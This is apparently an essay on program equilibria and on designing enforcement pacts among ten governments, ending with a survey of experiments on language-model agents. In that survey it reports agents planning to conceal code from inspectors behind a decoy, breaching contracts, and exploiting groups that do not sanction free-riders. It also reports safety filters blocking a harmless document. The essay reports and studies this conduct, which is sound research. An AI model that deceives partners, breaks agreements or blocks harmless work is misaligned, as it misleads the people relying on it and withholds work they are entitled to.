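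Raising ε shortens the chains of simulations but gives defectors more. A player who always defects against Oesterheld's program gains 3ε on average, and the program's owner loses ε. With ε = 0.05, the defector gains 0.15 and the owner loses 0.05, which hardly matters in a game for points. In a pact, the same ε would mean that a member fights alone in one case out of twenty.

In the 2022 note, Oesterheld found that members who had chosen different repairs would still cooperate with one another. DUPOC, CIMCIC and his own program all cooperate with each other, and so does a more cautious variant of DUPOC if the members set its tolerance suitably. Only the copy test fails to cooperate with the others. Two governments could therefore write their programs separately, on different principles, and still be bound to each other.

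In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer regard programs that run their opponents as more practical than programs that search for proofs. This advantage is probably greatest for neural networks, because anyone with a copy of a network can run it, but proving what it will do is usually infeasible.

### Checking the theory by machine

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues posed an "easy" exercise about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. They answered that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, found that Löb's theorem refutes this. Against a program that always cooperates, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the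 other defects" is true only if DIMCID defects. A proof of the statement would make DIMCID defect, and so make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so DIMCID defects.

Duclaux and colleagues rebuilt the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, which doesn't weaken the proofs, because the checker rejects any faulty step whoever wrote it. The programs never ran against one another because their proof searches, though finite, would take impractically long. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved what each search would find.

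They also settled a question that Critch and colleagues had left open, namely what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC turns it into CUPOD. In the formal system that Duclaux and colleagues chose, the same exchange turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length. It follows that the two programs must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be DUPOC that defects and CUPOD that is left cooperating alone. With the payoffs used here, which are also theirs, the row program gets:

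| Row program | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against DUPOC | Against CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DUPOC | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| CUPOD | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Nothing in the table does better than DUPOC in any column except the first, where defecting against an unconditional cooperator is worth 3.

Duclaux and colleagues added four programs to these, making a library of eight. One, TitForTatBot, cooperates with exactly those members of the library that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. The others are DBot and EBot, which exploit unconditional cooperators, and OBot, which exploits TitForTatBot. The researchers then looked for every equilibrium in which each player picks a program from the library, possibly at random. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which one can build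 the rest by mixing, in three connected groups.

In one group of equilibria, both players always cooperate and get 2 each, and in another they always defect and get 0. A single symmetric equilibrium lies between these groups. In it, players randomize among unconditional cooperation, OBot and EBot. Both players cooperate in 11 out of 18 cases, and each gets 1.5 on average.

DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chooses it with probability at least 1/9. If an opponent chose unconditional cooperation more than 2/3 of the time, a defector would get more than 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation. With unconditional cooperation at 2/3, TitForTatBot can have a probability of at most 2/9, or OBot would get more than 2. The remaining 1/9 must go to DUPOC, which neither a defector nor OBot can exploit, so a mostly trusting population can stay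 cooperative only if some of its members verify.

To test whether players would reach the cooperative group, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows whenever it earns more than the average. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. DUPOC was sometimes the only survivor, but more often it shared the population with unconditional cooperators and TitForTatBot.

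The table suggests why defection didn't last. A few DUPOCs among programs that always defect lose nothing to them and get 2 whenever they meet each other, so their share grows. An unconditional cooperator in the same position loses 1 at nearly every meeting. A government that adopted DUPOC before anyone else would likewise lose only computing time when dealing with those that had not.

The result varies a little with the set-up. In a library of ten programs, 97.5 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation. In the library of eight, two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem in logic about how long a proof must be to show that another proof search fails. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that such a proof is too long for the programs to find. If the programs can find it, 95.9 per cent of the populations reach full cooperation. These shares are high, but they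 come from a small set of programs that researchers picked, with success measured by imitation over many meetings, and governments drafting a pact would not get thousands of attempts.

### What the programs take for granted

All of these results assume that the text a program reads is the text of the program actually running. Nothing in the mathematics stops a player from displaying DUPOC while running a program that always defects, and such a player would collect 3 from every honest DUPOC it met. Duclaux and colleagues call exact reading of the other program a strong assumption, and they also study programs that learn only part of the truth about each other.

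For a promise to bind, the program's output must also determine the action. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out what they select. In a game on paper, a program that outputs "cooperate" has cooperated, but one that outputs "embargo" in the real world needs customs officers, banks or other machines to carry it out, and its owner may be able to switch it off first. Kalai and colleagues' basic example of a commitment device, borrowed from the economist Thomas Schelling, is an agent with an irreversible instruction, and it binds largely because the instruction can't be reversed.

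A disclosed escape clause would be easier to deal with than a hidden one. Suppose a member's program contains the line "cooperate, unless the ministry sends a countermanding order". A DUPOC reading it could not prove that the member will cooperate, because that depends on an order the ministry might still send. The DUPOC would therefore defect, and the member would lose the pact's protection on the day it joined, before any attack.

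## Designing an enforcement pact for many members

A program that cooperates with one verified partner needs one main change to work among ten members, which is that it has to count. The pact program, the one that binds a member to enforce, is short in outline:

```
when the trigger is met, with X as the aggressor:
    count = 0
    for each member M except X, this member included:
        if M has passed inspection as bound by an equivalent rule:
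            count = count + 1
    if count >= K: act
    otherwise: stay out
```

K is the number of bound members the pact requires. Rules can be equivalent without having the same text. The count excludes X because X may have signed the pact too. If X were counted, it could release the others from the pact by failing its own inspection. Members also need a shared list of who has passed inspection. If each kept its own list, one member might count six and act while another counted five and did not, and the one that acted could lose 2 without achieving anything.

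The choice of K changes what a member gains by adopting the program, or "joining". Members of the ten that have not joined are outsiders. As before, a member that acts loses 2, stopping the attack takes six members and is worth 5 to all ten, and outsiders do not act.

| Design and own choice | Four or fewer others join | Exactly five others join | Six to eight others join | All nine others join |
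|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity (K = 10): join | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unanimity: stay outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quorum (K = 6): join | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quorum: stay outside | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Quorum with a penalty of 3: join | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quorum with a penalty of 3: stay outside | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The loss of 2 for acting with too few others does not appear in the table, because a bound member acts only when enough others are bound. All three designs therefore remove that risk, but they deal with free-riding differently.

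### Unanimity

If the pact takes effect only when all ten members join, joining is never worse than staying outside, and it is better when the other nine have joined. Staying outside no longer yields the tempting payoff of 5, because a single refusal keeps the pact from binding anyone.

The pact's weakness is inspection. If each of ten members passes with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all ten pass with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If every member must separately inspect and pass every other, that takes 90 inspections, and the chance that all of them succeed is only about 1 per cent. Inspecting early helps because it leaves time for a second attempt. If a member that fails by accident can correct the fault and try once more with the same chance of passing, the probability that all ten pass rises to about 98 per cent.

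Even a 60 per cent chance of being stopped would deter the aggressor in the example, which attacks only if it puts that chance below 1/3. But an aggressor that can find out the inspection results will attack when a member has failed. It could also bribe a member to fail. Success is worth 10 to the aggressor, so it could pay one member 4, which is more than the 3 that member gets from the pact.

Unanimity is also wasteful, because six members are enough to stop the attack. The ten members get 30 points in total if they all act, but 38 if only six do. The program could instead draw six by lot, giving each member an average of 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 3.8 points if nobody drawn fails. But all six must succeed, and if each does so 95 per cent of the time, they stop the attack only 74 per cent of the time. Drawing seven raises that to 96 per cent and gives each member about 3.4 points on average, after accounting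 for the extra member's action.

An ordinary association often cannot run such a lottery. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, describe a community event that needs three volunteers out of ten and is worth 0.5 to each person. On the same scale, the burden of volunteering ranges from almost 0 for some people to 1 for others. Everyone would agree beforehand to a random draw, because a 30 per cent chance of volunteering is a burden of at most 0.3 on average. But anyone whose burden is above 0.5 would refuse once drawn. Battaglini and Palfrey therefore study what organisations can achieve when they can only ask people to volunteer. Members bound by a pact program have given up the option of refusing, so they can use the lottery.

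### A quorum of six

With K = 6, the pact survives several failed inspections. If all ten join and each has a 0.95 probability of passing, the probability that at least six pass is above 99.9 per cent.

However, a member who expects six others to join gets 3 by joining and 5 by staying outside, so members now have a reason to free-ride by not joining instead of by not acting. A higher quorum limits this free-riding and is still less fragile than requiring unanimity. With K = 8, at most two of the ten members can free-ride, and if all ten join, enough pass inspection to meet the quorum about 99 per cent of the time.

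The quorum of six is still better than having no program. Suppose the members decide once, simultaneously, and each joins with the same probability. In one equilibrium that probability is about 56 per cent, and six or more join about 54 per cent of the time, which is often enough to deter this aggressor. Without the program, nobody acts in the only equilibrium where all ten behave alike. With the quorum, each member's payoff averages about 1.95 if an attack comes, well below the 3 from unanimity with perfect inspection.

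Drawing lots helps here too, since joining is less of a burden when a member might not have to act. If the program draws exactly six from those who join, the equilibrium probability of joining rises to about 60 per cent, the chance of a quorum to 63 per cent and the average payoff to 2.4. Battaglini and Palfrey call this a volunteer-based organisation, in which nobody acts unless enough people volunteer. They show that for large groups it is close to the best an organisation can do by asking alone.

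In Battaglini and Palfrey's model, members' costs differ and are private. If the number of members needed grows faster than the two-thirds power of the group's size, the chance of success falls towards zero as the group grows, even with the best such organisation. It falls slowly, though, whereas an unorganised group beyond a certain size has no chance at all. They conclude that very large societies need an authority able to compel people.

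In practice, members can watch one another join, which may make matters worse. McEvoy points out that when a coalition does not need everyone, potential members should in theory try to be among the first to opt out, leaving the burden to those still undecided. In the example, if the first four governments to decide rule out joining and the others believe them, the remaining six have no better choice than to join.

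### The economics of joining

Economists have debated whether this problem challenges the Coase theorem, which states that people who can bargain and enforce agreements without cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, objected that people must first decide whether to take part in the bargaining. They modelled this as a two-stage game in which each person independently decides whether to participate, and then only the participants bargain. The outcomes ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even a very small transaction cost could upset the efficient equilibrium.

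Dixit and Olson's objection applies in full to a pact program, because the program makes agreements enforceable and they already assume enforceability. In the table, joining a quorum pact and staying outside both give 0 when four or fewer others join. If inspection lowers a member's payoff by even 0.1, joining gives −0.1, and a member who expects so few others to join has a reason to stay out.

Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, set out two possible replies to Dixit and Olson. One is that the dispute concerns goods from which nobody can be excluded, so property rights are not well defined. The other is that Dixit and Olson's game has efficient equilibria, and it is unclear why the players should fail to coordinate on one. They then give an example to which neither reply applies. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32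 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the cost equally, each gains 8.

Suppose instead that one family refuses to contribute and waits. The other can still profit by buying a cable and selling access afterwards, with the two families splitting the value of access equally. The buyer gains 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the poor one, so it buys the poor one. The family that waited gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by cooperating.

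The example assumes that the family that waits cannot make an offer of its own in the meantime, which Ellingsen and Paltseva concede is debatable. In a later model, presented in *Confining the Coase Theorem* (2016), they found that negotiations between two players are always efficient. But with more than two players and voluntary participation, they still found situations in which every equilibrium that meets their consistency test is inefficient. Negotiation may therefore produce an efficient pact between two governments but fail to do so among ten.

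Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in the laboratory and found that voluntary participation reduced efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted, particularly in larger groups.

*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) reports the experiment closest to a quorum pact. Groups of six people voted on how many members a coalition needed, and then each person decided whether to join. If the coalition reached that size, its members had to contribute. In some groups every contribution added to the common benefit, so it was efficient for all six to join, and in most rounds all six did.

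In other groups, contributions beyond the third added nothing. In the version where everyone had the same payoffs, three contributors ended with 13.5 each and the three free-riders with 23.5 each, while everyone had 10 if no coalition formed. Coalitions formed in only about half the rounds. The efficient coalition of three formed in 23 per cent of rounds, and the wasteful coalition of all six in 18 per cent. Even when a group had chosen to require three members, a coalition of three formed only about half the time. McEvoy and colleagues explain this by an aversion to inequality, which can lead people to give up their own money to stop others from free-riding.

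A program will not do that unless its owner designed it to, but governments decide whether to adopt the program, and they may well feel the same resentment. This is a practical reason to prefer unanimity, or a lottery among all ten, even where a quorum of six would be enough to win.

Members could also choose their own values of K. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a mechanism in which each person announces a willingness to contribute if at least k people contribute in total. Some announcements are free of risk. In the ten-member example, a government that announces six can never end up acting in a failed defence. Reischmann and Oechssler proved that if people revise such risk-free announcements step by step, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without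 somebody else doing worse. In their laboratory experiments, subjects using the mechanism contributed significantly more than those who simply chose whether to contribute.

Efficiency does not determine which members act, though. If all ten members announce a threshold of six, all ten act, and any one of them can gain 2 by withdrawing. Members can keep withdrawing until six are left, which is a stable and efficient outcome with four free-riders.

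### A penalty on outsiders

A third design keeps the quorum and has the pact program penalise outsiders, for example by restricting trade with them. Without the penalty, an outsider would get 5 and a joiner 3, so the penalty must exceed 2. It may have to be somewhat larger if imposing it lowers the members' own payoffs. Suppose each penalised outsider lowers every bound member's payoff by 0.25. If six others are already in, a government that joins still has three outsiders to penalise and gets 2.25, so the penalty must exceed 2.75. A penalty of 3 is enough, and once all ten governments have joined, nobody has to impose it.

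The inspection covers the whole rule, including the penalty. A program that would fight the aggressor but go on trading with outsiders is not equivalent, so its owner counts as an outsider and also loses 3. Second-order free-riding does not return among bound members, because by joining they gave up the choice of whether to punish.

The pact still has to attract its first six members. It imposes no penalty until then, so a government that expects nobody else to join loses nothing by staying outside. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) similarly finds that linking trade to goods such as a stable climate at best produces a coordination game, in which countries do well by cooperating if they expect the others to cooperate. That is a much easier problem than the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the link can also coerce a country that had good reasons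 to stay outside.

Excluding outsiders from protection would be a milder penalty. Ellingsen and Paltseva note that if a club were forced to refuse access to outsiders, everyone in their model would join. They reject the assumption because the club would always gain by selling access later. A pact program could remove that objection by binding its members to refuse. But in the example, members who left an outsider to be conquered would each give up a gain of 3, and the aggressor would keep what it had taken.

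### Ten programs that run one another

Checking other members by simulation may never finish when there are more than two players. In the two-player version, each program cooperates at once with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its partner. Cooper and colleagues show that if each of three programs simulates both of the others, every simulation starts nearly two more on average. The probability that the process ever ends is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5 per cent when ε = 0.05.

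Simulating one randomly chosen partner avoids the explosion, but a program may then be unable to determine who deserted first. Suppose Britain's program simulates France's and finds that France stays out. France may be deserting, or it may be punishing Italy for an earlier desertion. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player game in which one player has to distinguish these cases, because it must choose which of the other two to punish.

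Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating any program. Otherwise it runs every program, itself included, on copies of the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. Each simulated program has a lower count than the program running it, so the process ends with probability 1. The result works like a repeated game in which each program sees everyone's earlier moves and can respond to them.

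The programs also have to store their simulation results. With ten members and ε = 0.05, the average count is 19. Without stored results, a count of 19 would take more than 10¹⁹ simulation runs, only 190 of which are different.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players whose programs share random numbers. It covers payoffs that the players can reach only by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets strictly more than its minimum. That minimum is 0 in the ten-member example, so the programs can sustain 3 each with all ten acting, or 3.8 each if they use the shared numbers to draw six members to act. If each member instead decided independently whether to act, all with the same probability, they could average at most about 3.26.

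Without shared random numbers, the theorem holds only for games in which each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. An enforcement pact is not such a game, because the value of one member's help depends on how many others are helping.

Cooper and colleagues use an example of three pirates with 30 pieces of gold to show how cooperation can fail. If all three share fairly, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. Two pirates who both hire lawyers can hold everyone to 9, but one lawyer is useless against a thief. Suppose one pirate's program rolls private dice and steals three times out of four. Each partner's simulations detect this at most three-quarters of the time, independently of the other partner's, so the two often fail to hire lawyers together. The thief averages 10.75, more than the 10 from sharing.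 If the partners respond by stealing as well, the thief still averages 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on halting, fair sharing by all three cannot be an equilibrium for programs that learn about one another only through simulation.

The ten-member pact has the same weakness. Suppose all ten are meant to act, but one program secretly stays out one time in twenty, which saves its owner 0.1 on average. To punish it, at least four of the other nine must withhold their help at once. If each independently notices only 5 per cent of the time, that happens in fewer than one in a thousand attacks. A condition derived by Cooper and colleagues confirms that programs of their type cannot sustain action by all ten members without shared random numbers.

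Members that rely on simulation should agree on a public source of random numbers that nobody can rig. They should also treat a program's use of private random numbers as a breach. The shared version makes this possible because its simulations show when a program has used them.

### Strength and shares

Changing K does not make a coalition stronger. If stopping the aggressor took seven members, a program with K = 6 could send six to act, and each would lose 2 without stopping the aggressor. Unlike governments, bound members could not hold back if they discovered the mistake during a crisis.

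Members also differ in strength, so counting them equally can mislead. Some treaties already weight their members. McEvoy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which took effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 consumption of the harmful substances. A pact program could count oil production or naval tonnage in the same way. If the League had required members with most of the world's oil production in 1935, it would have known at once that it had no quorum for an embargo, because the United States was not a member. That would have been useful to know, but it would not have brought the United States in. An indispensable member has a veto, as every member does under unanimity, and can demand concessions for joining.

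The members must also agree on how to divide the burden. In the example, they could name six governments to act every time, draw lots with equal odds, or weight the lots so that the richest are chosen more often. Cooper and colleagues' theorem allows all of these, because each leaves every member with more than 0. But if five governments write programs that accept only equal lots and the other five write programs that accept only weighted ones, neither group has a quorum and nobody acts, although all ten were willing to.

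Each member could state its own share. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022), people could offer a chosen amount on condition that total contributions reached a chosen level. Almost 80 per cent of outcomes were Pareto efficient when everyone knew what the good was worth to the others. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) found that coalitions did not attract more members by asking less of them. It also found that efficiency rose substantially when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all. A pact could use this rule to set its members' shares, but the lowest proposal might be too little to stop the aggressor.

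## Whether today's language-model agents can write and keep such agreements

Members of a pact must write a conditional rule, understand everyone else's, and do what they promised. They can use formal proof to understand rules written as short programs, but nobody can supply such proofs for most real software. Language models offer a less exact way to understand the rules. A language model is a neural network trained on text to produce more text, including computer code, and an agent is such a model set to pursue a goal by taking actions. Researchers have begun to test these agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, with and without binding agreements.

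### Reading another party's rule

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand strategic code. They gave twelve models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They then ran the programs to check the answers. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. It was still right 84 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their labels. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict.

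An accuracy of 88 per cent would be too low for a pact that requires unanimity. If each of ten honest members had an 88 per cent chance of passing inspection, independently of the rest, all ten would pass only 28 per cent of the time, but a quorum of six would be met more than 99 per cent of the time. A quorum would not help, however, when the model wrongly accepts a program that will desert, and members that use the same model would probably make the same mistake about the same program.

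Members could also write their rules in ordinary language. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes nine strategies for a game in which one player holds 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or takes everything. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides which of these actions the first player's strategy implies. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) judged all 81 combinations, and any two of them agreed on at least 93.8 per cent. They disagreed only about borderline cases, such as whether a lenient strategy counted as subsidising defectors. A pact program makes the same kind of judgement when it checks whether another member's rule is equivalent to its own.

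One of the nine strategies, Mirror, shares with another player if and only if that player would share with it. When two Mirrors meet, both sharing and both taking are consistent with this rule. The models chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the model reading the strategies, since the strategies themselves don't determine the outcome. Governments that relied on such wording would depend on how the model tends to interpret it, which its developer might change in the next version.

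The reader can also fail to answer. Claude Fable 5's safety filters blocked eight of the cases, all involving one harmless document, so an older model judged them instead.

### Writing a rule in response

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player who takes a coin of the other's colour gains 1 point while the other loses 2. The agents all used the model Kimi-K2 and played ten independent runs of ten stages each. At every stage, each agent submitted a program that could read its opponent's program during play. Before writing its next program, each agent saw its opponent's previous one.

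The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. All three types scored best against the cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In GPT-4o's classification of the strategies, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, while deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation.

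In one run of the Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move. It planned to hide the prediction behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and to keep any mention of prediction out of the code. The finished program left out the decoy, and a careful reader can see that it works out the opponent's reply. A pact's inspectors could not count on every attempt at concealment being this clumsy.

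These games provide less evidence about readable programs than their set-up suggests. The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and later relied mainly on the record of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which ordinary players can use without seeing any code.

A smaller experiment came closer to the copy test, in which a program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that would cooperate with similar programs. The two agents in each of ten pairs wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played twenty rounds. They cooperated in 85.5 per cent of all moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed a round of mutual cooperation. Those figures would fit eight pairs that cooperated throughout and two that mostly failed to. However, the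 instructions suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat when in doubt, so it is unclear how much comparing code contributed.

The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful types of agent spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, developed a systematic procedure for writing replies to another player's program. A language model reads the program, writes the best reply it can, and revises it using scores from trial games and the results of software tests. The other player's program then goes through the same process. The model serves as an approximate interpreter of the programs, because no general method can determine with certainty what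 an arbitrary program will do. They report that the procedure solved several standard coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative game played on a grid.

Those tasks reward players for working together, so they do not test whether an agent would keep a bargain when it could gain by breaking it. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a procedure that searches for best replies would exploit an unconditional cooperator but cooperate with DUPOC, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will too. This gives members of a pact good reason to adopt a rule that checks whether others will cooperate, and to do so before they let anyone optimise against it.

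### What contracts and mediators changed

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of getting self-interested agents to cooperate. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games:

- a trust game, in which one player can invest and the other can share the returns or keep them
- a traveller's dilemma, in which two players name prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other
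- a public goods game, in which three players can each contribute to a common fund or free-ride

The researchers told six models to maximise their own points and ran every combination of models three times in every game. This produced more than 50,000 decisions.

When the models played once, with no mechanism to support cooperation, the newer ones defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step first. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time, though it free-rode in about 80 per cent of its public goods decisions.

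A mediator is a third party that chooses for any player who delegates to it. It follows a published plan, and its choice depends on which players have delegated. In the public goods game, for example, it could contribute for all three players if all three delegate, and otherwise contribute for none of them. This is the same rule as a pact that requires unanimity.

A contract instead makes players pay one another depending on what they do. In the public goods game, each player gets 1.5 if all three contribute, while a lone free-rider gets 2 and the others get 1. If a contract charges every free-rider 1 and splits the money between the other two players, a lone free-rider ends up with 1, less than the 1.5 it would get by contributing. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on which proposal to use.

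The table shows each model's average payoff over the four games, on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

| Model | No mechanism | Repeated play | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
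| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Contracts therefore recovered about 80 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation, and mediators about 70 per cent. Gemini scored above 1 because payments from other players raised its payoff above that of mutual cooperation. Claude did worse with contracts than with mediators, partly because it was sometimes too generous, though its result with contracts is very uncertain (±0.29). GPT-4o did badly with mediators because it often didn't delegate even when it was clearly in its interest to do so.

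Reputation helped much less. Players who changed partners every round recovered 32 per cent of the gains when they could see a partner's recent actions, and 23 per cent when they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the models made good use of the extra information. In theory it should help, because it shows whether someone defected out of greed or to punish a defector, and members need to know this to deal with second-order free-riding.

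Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. Average payoffs rose to at least 99 per cent of the cooperative level with contracts, mediators or repeated play, but fell to 2 per cent without a mechanism. Cooperation can therefore survive competition between agents if the rules make cooperating profitable. A pact should not have to depend on more than self-interest, and most of the models' explanations gave self-interest as at least part of the reason for their choices.

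The quality of the proposals is also encouraging. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding whatever the others did, and sometimes better. Proposals for mediators were less reliable in that game, and those from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed. But the agents needed only one good proposal, because they could all vote for it, just as ten governments making a pact need only one competent draft.

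These models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. The contracts also rely on players being able to transfer whatever they value to one another, which is easy with points but much harder with safety from invasion.

### Keeping a promise that nothing enforces

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had agents negotiate agreements that take time to carry out. Two copies of the same model each cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour at every step. On many boards, at least one player needs chips that only the other has. The researchers tested six models on 80 boards. In one version, a player could promise to pay for the other's later moves and then refuse. In others, the players first negotiated a contract, which was either code that software carried out or a conversation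 that a judge model reread at every turn. The researchers found that contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

Even the contracts written in code could fail, because a player might already have spent the chips it owed. The software then cut that player's score to zero, but the other player still did not get the chips. A pact program could likewise order a blockade when its owner has no ships to spare.

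*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without enforcement. Two agents negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language, then had to make payments and deliveries over several weeks while prices changed and goods spoiled. When paired with partners that kept the contract, the agents broke it in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes, and making the contract easier to satisfy did not reduce breaches.

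Instructing the agents not to defect, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, reduced breaches to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the agents also earned significantly less. A government that wanted its agent to win every negotiation might therefore omit such instructions.

The agents also drafted contracts poorly when conditions were unpredictable. In one such setting, only three of nine model pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. Unless prompted, the agents did not add contingency clauses that could have improved the contract. This is a serious weakness because a pact has to settle its exceptions before anyone knows who the aggressor will be.

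Agents do not always put their own results first. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others during the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. But a pact cannot rely on such loyalty, because nobody had specified or checked it in advance.

### Paying to punish

An enforcement pact requires its members to bear a loss to punish someone else, which is harder than cooperating with a willing partner. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models of several sizes in a public goods game where agents could pay to sanction one another after each round.

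Adding the sanctions lowered contributions. Calling the sanction a "fee" or a "deduction" did not explain the drop, which the study attributes to the cost of sanctions. In models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), agents that contributed more were also punished more. That pattern may not hold for larger models, and the researchers had to use software to convert the agents' written answers into numbers. Still, a pact whose members punished the governments that contributed most would be worse than a pact without sanctions.

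*Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that agents agreed on among themselves with rules produced by an outside optimisation process. The outside process produced rules with costly punishment, such as an instruction to spend one token on punishing any player that had contributed less than ten. The agents themselves were reluctant to adopt sanctions against their own members. One group instead required a minimum contribution and described the rule as though it would be enforced automatically, but nothing in the simulation enforced it. Each agent read the rule and decided whether to comply. The League's members were in much the same position under Article 16, once each could judge for itself whether it had to act.

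Some agents may avoid joining a group that imposes sanctions. According to *PAVE* (2026), a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between an institution that punished free-riders and one that did not. Agents based on models trained to reason chose the institution without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the one with sanctions and cooperated. Because the agents best able to work out their own advantage stayed outside, a pact may need to penalize outsiders or include a rule that gives them nothing to exploit.

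One of Glass's nine strategies, Cooperation coalition, takes everything from defectors and from players that share with defectors. It finished second, with 59.005 points to Mirror's 59.055. Glass then simulated populations in which successful strategies spread quickly. About 80 per cent of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended with Mirror, Cooperation coalition and another conditional strategy each making up roughly a third of the population.

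Punishment is profitable in this game, so that result does not show that agents can overcome second-order free-riding. A player that punishes keeps all 60 units instead of 30, and risks only that others will refuse to share with it later. A government that imposes an embargo loses trade immediately, so the success of Cooperation coalition is weak evidence about whether agents would impose one.

### What carries over to an enforcement pact

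The experiments most strongly support using language models to draft agreements. The models can produce rules that make cooperation worthwhile, and several models can check a draft before anyone adopts it. Inspection is harder, because a pact's inspectors have to understand programs whose owners may want to mislead them. They also have to establish that a member will fight when fighting would harm it, which is different from showing that it will cooperate with a friendly partner in a game for points.

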